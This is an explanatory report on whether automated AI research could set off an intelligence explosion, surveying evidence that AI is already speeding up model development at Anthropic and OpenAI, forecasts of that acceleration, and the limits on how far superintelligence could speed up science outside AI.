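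Retraining matters more if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's examples, software becomes infinitely efficient five months after AI takes over research if new algorithms work immediately. Retraining lengthens this to 16 months if the first run takes 100 days, and to 10 months if it takes 30 days. This is good evidence that retraining would slow an acceleration without stopping it. But it does little to show that efficiency would still become infinite, because Forethought's model assumes the AI is retrained continuously, and so sets no minimum length for a round of retraining.

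### What exactly becomes infinite?

Chalmers admitted that rescaling a measure of intelligence can make an acceleration disappear. A mathematical singularity is harder to remove. If *A* grows beyond every limit before some date, so does its logarithm. Switching to a logarithmic scale can therefore change whether growth is super-exponential, but not whether the measure goes to infinity.

Two scales measuring the same progress can disagree about whether it reaches infinity if one of them has a maximum. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. Suppose a system fails on one task in 10, then on one in 100, then on one in 1,000, and finally on none. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9% to 100%. The first measure becomes infinite because the system has stopped making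 mistakes.

Physicists had similar trouble with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remained whatever coordinates they used.

METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, resembles the time between failures. Ord points out that an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work that METR tests, however long the task. Such a system might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or having original ideas. Another system might do the same work with far less computing power, or solve much harder problems.

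Efficiency has the same weakness. AI has recently improved most where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Unlimited computing power might not help nearly as much in fields where nobody can easily score an answer. A narrow measure of AI could therefore go to infinity without producing a superintelligence. Ord adds that a measure like the time horizon would be unlikely to drive the feedback loop to infinity, because it records how long AI can work without failing, whereas the loop depends on how fast AI works.

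### Ceilings and phases

Even a feedback loop with no minimum generation time would have to stop somewhere. Discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume that it stops only at perfect intelligence, but Ord lists several ceilings that could come first:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system.
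- Resources are limited. The sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so if an intelligence with the resources of the whole galaxy could be greater, it would be a very long time coming.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm.
- Training data leave out a lot, especially knowledge that people never put into words.
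- The first self-improving systems may have flaws that stop the process before it reaches any of these limits.

Limited data may constrain AI progress less than it seems to. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that improving AI software partly means getting it to learn the same things from less data. Above human level, AI would have to make better training data than any that exists, and Forethought expects this to slow progress but not end it. This argument is strongest in fields where AI can test its own work.

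Because the ceilings differ, two intelligence explosions could also end at very different levels. One might stop a little above the best humans because its neural networks had reached their limit, while another might find a better design and continue.

If generation time reaches its minimum before intelligence reaches its ceiling, and each round still improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects four phases:

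1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and each round gets shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at the speed of machines.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and progress slows to a plateau.

Ord finds this path plausible, but he doesn't forecast it. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026), he said recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

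People in the second phase would find it hard to tell how it will end. Suppose AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, AI never becomes infinitely capable, but someone using the power-law equation would conclude that a mathematical singularity was coming. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future of the feedback loop, so a few months of measurements can't settle it. Ord therefore suggests that laboratories report their generation times.

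### How uncertain is the date?

Research progresses unevenly, with a breakthrough in some months and nothing in others. Li and colleagues added this unevenness to the usual power-law equation by assuming that ideas arrive at random times. Each idea improves the software by the same percentage, and better software makes the next idea likely to arrive sooner.

With randomness, whether the model reaches infinity still depends only on whether *r* is above 1, but the date can become very uncertain. Li and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' estimates and varied the size of the ideas. The table shows times in months from full automation, and the range covers 90% of outcomes.

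| Effect of each idea on efficiency | Average date of infinity | Range | Average time until an observer can detect acceleration | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 (130 ideas) | 10.1 |
| Adds 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 (30 ideas) | 5.6 |
| Doubles it | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 (9 ideas) | 1.7 |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 (5 ideas) | 0.3 |

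If progress comes from many small ideas, luck averages out and the date is fairly certain, but if it comes from a few large ones, early good or bad luck can shift it a lot. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts, and nobody has measured how large a typical idea is.

Waiting doesn't make the forecast any more precise in relative terms. If each idea doubles efficiency, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is about 10 to 32 months when efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months, and about two to seven months when it is doubling every month. A government that needed a year to prepare and wanted a 95% chance of being ready would have to start while the doubling time was still at least 5.6 months, which in this example is before AI has taken over all the research.

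These ranges assume that *r* is known, but its value is uncertain. Li and colleagues also let *r* vary over a range similar to one of Ho and Whitfill's, with 90% of the probability between 0.73 and 2.09. This gives a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Growth in the model always reaches infinity when *r* is above 1, but the wait can be arbitrarily long when *r* is barely above 1, which makes the average wait infinite.

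### How early could anyone tell?

The last two columns of the table come from a test that strongly favours the observer, who sees every idea arrive, knows the initial rate of ideas, and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer has to decide whether progress is accelerating or growing at a steady exponential rate, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

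If each idea raises efficiency by 1%, the observer can decide after about six and a half months, with most of the time before the infinity still left. If each idea doubles efficiency, the decision takes more than 17 months on average. By then, research is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and the infinity is less than two months away.

Small ideas help because they provide more evidence. If the acceleration from each idea is eight times weaker, the observer needs only about four times as many ideas, so the total acceleration when the observer decides is half as large on a logarithmic scale.

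A real observer would do worse. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that someone who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of ideas is enough to rule out acceleration, because it could always be too weak for the test to detect. It is also unclear what counts as one idea. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped them into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. An observer could count 722 ideas, 372, or some smaller number that turned out to matter for AI research.

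### Fast enough without infinity

As the reply to Felten implied, a technological singularity can happen without a mathematical one. With a one-month minimum, Solomonoff's computers still improve more in a month than they used to in a year. In Ord's second phase, growth speeds up from a human pace to a machine pace and then levels off. If the machine pace is ten times the human one, a decade of progress happens every year, which Ord considers dangerous even though the shape of the curve hasn't changed. Large jumps are still more likely than not in the model from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, even though it includes a ceiling.

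Conversely, even if some measure of AI became infinite, that would not be enough to cause a technological singularity, since a system that never failed at office software might do little for medicine or energy. The effect on history depends more on how far the pace of technological change rises before generation times reach their minimum, and on how much of the acceleration spreads beyond software.

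## Is AI speeding up AI research now?

AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and probably at its main rivals too. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for most of the speedup. The evidence for self-sustaining acceleration is much weaker. Staff, spending and compute have all kept growing, so nobody has yet seen whether AI research would keep accelerating if they stayed fixed.

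### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, after four years of constant output. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

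According to a later figure from Anthropic, quoted by Chan and colleagues, AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026 with people overseeing it only in broad terms, up from 1% in March. This measures automation better than lines of code do, but 26% is still a modest share. If that work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research and development would go about 1.35 times as fast.

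OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the total running time of the company's AI agents overtook its researchers' working hours in June, and that by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. But researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

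OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. This growth in an input to research is only indirect evidence that research got faster, although companies don't usually devote that much more compute to something that isn't helping. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but the company's total compute had grown significantly too, and that may explain the extra experiments as much as the AI agents do.

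### From more code to faster research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code might mean for research as a whole. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else:

increase in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's estimate depends surprisingly little on how well code can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across most of the plausible range. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have shifted their time away from coding. To write eight times as much code in less time, they would have needed AI to make coding enormously faster, which freed many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will have spent most of their time on it, and a smaller gain in coding speed would be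 enough to produce the same amount of code.

The estimated gain depends much more on the value of the extra lines. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count to the same degree, and helps less with the most important code, the gain falls to a factor of about two. People also write programs they would not have bothered with before, such as one that diagrams every task in a project. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

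Researchers also need computers, so doubling their output doesn't double the pace of research. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety at Redwood Research:

speed of research = (increase in researchers' output)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require multiplying output by about 3.5, though estimates of this multiplier vary a lot. Greenblatt guessed around five in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, while Anthropic had implied something closer to 40.

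Surveys of staff give higher estimates than Kwa's but are less reliable. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff reported producing four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. In a survey by METR (2026), the median technical worker reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's (2026) review of a risk report that Anthropic published in February found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how the company framed the questions.

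The trend in these answers is probably more reliable than their level. Respondents to METR's survey put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

### Are the models improving faster?

More output per researcher matters only if the models get better sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at the company, interviews with about fifteen employees, and internal data. It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) described the result as twice the pace of a year ago, but METR's baseline is the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025.

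The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| How METR measured the change | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
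| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone sped things up by a factor of about 1.8, which matches Kwa's calculation. The match is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation because both estimates use Anthropic's data.

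Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers advance faster. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The exact size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at capabilities advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation of research as a plausible cause. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from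 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has crossed the twofold threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But we can't tell from one doubling whether it compounds, because a one-off speed-up would look the same at this stage.

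An earlier acceleration is a reason to be cautious about what causes faster progress. Epoch AI, which maintains the public index, found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI was doing very little research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. A good idea from human researchers can therefore nearly double the rate of progress on this index by itself.

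The index may also make progress look broader than it is. Epoch AI compared four measures and found acceleration in three, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth, which tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

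When Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up, because the model was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained its performance. More data points have arrived since. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's public index, five points above the previous record. That gain took about two months, compared with about four at the earlier trend of roughly 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score within days.

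### Longer tasks and cheaper training

According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that AI can complete alone now doubles about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. But Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in this measure to October 2024, six months after the acceleration in its index, so this change also began before AI was doing much research. Anthropic's examples show no further acceleration. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, though three models are too few to show a slowdown.

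Software efficiency is closer to what models of the feedback loop describe. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700. That is about 2.5-fold a year, but an average over seven years can't show whether the pace rose in 2026. Recent gains are also hard to measure because outsiders know little about how much compute went into training models released since 2024.

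### Can AI decide what to try?

A laboratory that can run any experiment almost instantly still has to choose good ones. If AI can't make those choices, they could limit the pace of research, so that it speeds up once instead of continuing to accelerate.

AI is already far better than people at some tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster.

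To compare Claude's research decisions with people's, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

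Anthropic has also let Claude plan a series of experiments. In a project it published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases.

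Judging which ideas are worth trying seems to be harder for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-written research ideas earned high ratings compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in AI's research taste and execution. Anthropic reports that Claude remains well behind people in choosing goals, and that people are better at deciding which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end.

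AI can plan experiments well and still be weak at choosing goals. In the supervision project, the agents could run an experiment, look at the score and change their plan, but someone choosing a research problem may wait months to learn whether they chose well. AI may therefore keep speeding up the search for more efficient software without helping much to decide which large research programmes to begin. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so rare insights may matter less than people think.

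### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

None of these measurements holds the inputs fixed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimated the strength of the loop from its parts, using the method of multiplying elasticities. They asked how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity for acceleration to sustain itself. The calculation has three steps:

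1. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. This comes from the historical relation between index scores and training compute, and assumes that better software helps as much as more compute.
2. Software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the returns to research effort, *r*, are 1. To achieve the next doubling of efficiency as quickly as the last, a laboratory needs twice the research effort.
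3. The 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort. That works out at roughly 15% for each point.

To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI had no effect on productivity at the start and had raised it fourfold by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. That is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half, and with fixed inputs each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the one before.

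The 9% is probably too high as an average. The authors think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, and it measures people's output, while research also depends on compute. With Kwa's estimate that research as a whole is 1.8 times as fast, the gain falls to less than 4% a point. But the gain has been growing quickly, which an average over 16 points doesn't show. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 to eight times the old level two quarters later. Acceleration depends on the gain from the next point, which may be much larger than the average.

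The 15% is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold yearly gain, which covers only pretraining, and they cite another estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, now that laboratories are running so many agents. Putting other values into their formula gives these thresholds:

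| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Needed per point if research effort triples yearly | Needed per point if it grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 23% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 20% |
| 6-fold | 9% | 14% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 11% |

The estimated 9% would be enough to sustain the loop in some of these cases and far too little in others, so the calibration doesn't rule out that the loop is already sustaining itself. But it makes this look unlikely, mainly because 9% is a generous estimate.

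Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains haven't reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They cite the same calibration, so their judgement isn't a separate estimate.

AI progress could accelerate greatly even if the loop stays below the threshold, as long as companies keep buying computers. Kwa considers a case in which researchers' output reaches 3.5 times its old level and compute grows eightfold in two years. Research would then run about five times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, ignoring any slowdown from ideas getting harder to find. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Acceleration that depends on buying more computers would slow down when the supply of money, chips or electricity stopped growing.

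### Forecasts and their record

In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at prediction) about a larger acceleration. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), they estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

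Those odds look low now that METR has assessed Anthropic and said a threefold acceleration would not surprise it. But the odds and the assessment concern different quantities. METR measured benchmark scores at one company, and those can rise faster without a matching change in effective compute.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor unaided would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about what AI will be able to do and could come true without any acceleration, so it doesn't contradict the 8% or the 20%.

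Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

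This record is a reason to raise the superforecasters' 8%, but it doesn't show by how much. AI capabilities can beat a forecast without research speeding up if the forecaster expected a slowdown or underestimated company spending. Todd found company leaders' forecasts closest to the truth, but those leaders also have an interest in optimism. OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. OpenAI met that date by its own measurements, and its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

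## How much could superintelligence speed up research outside AI?

The argument that superintelligence would transform technology rests on two claims: that automated AI research will produce a vast number of superhuman AI systems, and that those systems will invent new technology within a few years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have studied the first claim closely and mostly assumed the second. It gives the example of Cotra, who expects superhuman AI to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft "a year or two into this process".

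AI researchers have been more cautious about the timing. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within 30 years.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the most detailed case for a large speed-up. They think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress, measured by the pace of the last hundred years, in less than ten years.

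Their argument starts by comparing how fast human and AI research effort grow. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, they estimated that AI's was growing at least 25-fold a year, because efficiency gains let the same computers run about ten times as many AI systems each year, and the compute for running them grew 2.5-fold. Once AI did as much research as people, the total would grow at close to AI's rate.

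They don't assume this rate will last. In their conservative case, training runs can't get any bigger and no software feedback loop takes hold, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human effort, an increase of about ten-million-fold. In their aggressive case, it grows 25-fold a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which is between the two rates.

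To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the research equation from Charles Jones, with technology in general in place of software:

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

Here *S* is total research effort, *A* is the level of technology, and *α* is a constant. The exponents come from Bloom and his colleagues' work on the US economy. To make progress ten times as fast, effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort then has to keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over a decade, effort has to increase about 620-fold in total. The conservative case supplies far more, and by their calculation it would bring over 300 years' worth of progress.

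Research also needs equipment and physical work, so they replace *S* with a mixture:

*S* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

*C* is thinking and *P* is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 is roughly the share of US research spending that goes on staff. If *P* doesn't grow, the required increase in thinking, calculated the same way, rises from about 620-fold to about 7,400-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the increase in their conservative case.

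The formula's weak point is that it lets more thinking make up for missing equipment without limit. With ten million times as much thinking, it predicts research about 4,700 times as fast in the same laboratories, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. That is hard to believe for a field that grows cells or builds telescopes. The exponents also come from a period when the number of researchers rose only about 20-fold, far less than the ten-million-fold increase considered here.

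MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the problem in a footnote, crediting Trammell. Suppose researchers do the most easily divided tasks first, so that extra researchers have less and less to do until the next experiment finishes. The growth rate of technology might rise only with the logarithm of research effort. Then a ten-million-fold increase in effort would raise technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. If the growth rate rose steadily from the first figure to the second over a decade, that decade would contain about 70 years' worth of progress, or less after accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They write that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear".

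### The returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by the chief executive of Anthropic, reaches a similar figure for biology without a growth model. Amodei asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are, meaning how much a task gains from a little more intelligence. An air force that is short of planes gains little from extra pilots, and a laboratory that is short of something else may gain little from extra intelligence. He lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

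- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so tiny errors grow until they ruin a prediction.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow things down.
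- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

Chaotic systems are the clearest example of where extra intelligence may help little. If errors in a forecast grow tenfold every week, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three weeks. A superintelligence could build better instruments, but each additional three weeks would require another thousandfold improvement in precision.

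Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. As evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several of them, and that biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general tool.

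The CRISPR delay is good evidence that a lack of cleverness sometimes held research back. But Amodei's examples are all discoveries that somebody eventually made, and many look obvious only in hindsight. They provide little evidence of how often biologists had the right idea and then spent years testing it.

He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, although both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up. The difference is that experiments have a minimum length, and researchers have to repeat them a minimum number of times. One year leaves time for only a few rounds, whereas thousands of projects could each go through many rounds in parallel over ten years.

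### A limit of five

Some people who take an intelligence explosion seriously doubt that it would make technology advance much faster. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, think an explosion could radically accelerate technology. But they grant that even generally superhuman AI may not speed it up by much, because running scientific experiments, obtaining specialised materials and complying with regulation take time. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) adds that biomedical research is also limited by how fast cells divide and organisms develop.

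Suppose a project is 80% thinking and 20% unavoidable waiting. At today's pace it takes ten years, of which eight are thinking and two are waiting. If AI thinks *k* times as fast as people,

speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/*k*)

| Speed of thinking | Time spent thinking | Time spent waiting | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 years | 2 years | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 10 months | 2 years | 3.6 times |
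| 100 times | 1 month | 2 years | 4.8 times |
| Unlimited | None | 2 years | 5 times |

This limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, underlies Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Going from ten times to a hundred times human speed saves less than nine months, and all further gains together save about one month.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same law to support Amodei's estimate, but the support is weak. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each depending on the last, then speeding up the routine part makes science at most ten times faster, which matches Amodei's figure. This calculation assumes that only the insights stay slow. But a superintelligence would be good at insight, and much of the routine work, such as running assays, can go only as fast as cells and chemicals allow.

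### When money can replace time

Not everything that AI can't do is waiting. Some of it is work for which a laboratory can hire more people or buy more machines. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory with a fixed budget that has to complete many different tasks, none of which it can skip. Under his main assumptions about how badly slow tasks hold back fast ones, the limit comes to

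largest speed-up = 1 / (share of current spending on tasks AI can't take over)²

The share is squared because AI helps in two ways. The laboratory no longer has to spend effort on the tasks AI does, and it can move the budget for those tasks to the remaining ones. The figures below assume that AI is free and does the tasks it takes over infinitely well. Initially, two-thirds of spending goes to people and one-third to machines and materials.

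| What AI takes over | Share of spending left | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines and materials do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All of what machines and materials do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus 25% of people's tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90% of people's tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

In this model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. AI has to take over about half of people's research tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible.

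The 225-fold figure is too high for most sciences because it assumes that AI can also do everything microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators do. If AI can't do half of that work, the same formula gives about 18-fold. Moving money helps only if more spending makes the remaining work go faster. If the fifth of a project that AI can't do is spending on technicians, the limit is 25-fold, but if it is two years of watching patients, the limit is fivefold, however large the budget.

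The evidence for Jones's main assumption is indirect. It comes from an earlier study of hundreds of fields, which estimated how a team's results depend on its individual members, and machines may not combine with people the way people combine with each other. Jones also points out that a computer can do matrix calculations in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding in economics has not advanced nearly as fast. This example is convincing about the effect of speeding up a single task, but less so about the effect of a superintelligence that could do most of an economist's work.

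Jones also expects a surge in AI to have larger effects at first than later in fields where ideas get harder to find. A laboratory that becomes ten times as productive will use up the easier ideas sooner. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between AI's growing contribution and the growing effort needed in each field, and note that the difference between the two is hard to measure at the start. If AI's contribution reaches a ceiling while the difficulty keeps rising, research outside AI would get a one-off speed-up that gradually fades.

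### Could a superintelligence avoid the waiting?

The limit of five assumes that the two years of waiting are fixed. Suppose they consist of eight experiments of three months each, done one after another. If thinking takes no time, the limit depends on how many rounds of experiments remain:

| Successive rounds | Waiting | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 years | 5 times |
| 4 | 1 year | 10 times |
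| 2 | 6 months | 20 times |
| 1 | 3 months | 40 times |

A superintelligence might need fewer rounds of experiments because it would choose better ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on designing them and analysing the results. They note that Einstein did not reach general relativity just by collecting data. But astronomers still had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test how much the sun bends starlight.

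Better ideas can also make experiments easier. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. Smaller trials save time on recruiting patients, but a trial for a slow disease still has to last long enough for the disease to progress.

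Running experiments in parallel also saves time, but the number of experiments needed rises steeply as the time falls. Suppose a problem takes ten experiments in a row, and each has two possible results that determine which experiment comes next. A laboratory that runs them one at a time needs ten experiments. If it runs each experiment alongside both of the experiments that could follow it, it can finish in five rounds, or half the time, with 15 experiments. Finishing in two rounds takes 62 experiments, and finishing in one takes 1,023, about a hundred times as many as running them one at a time. Some experiments can't run in parallel at all, for example when one needs mice bred in the previous one.

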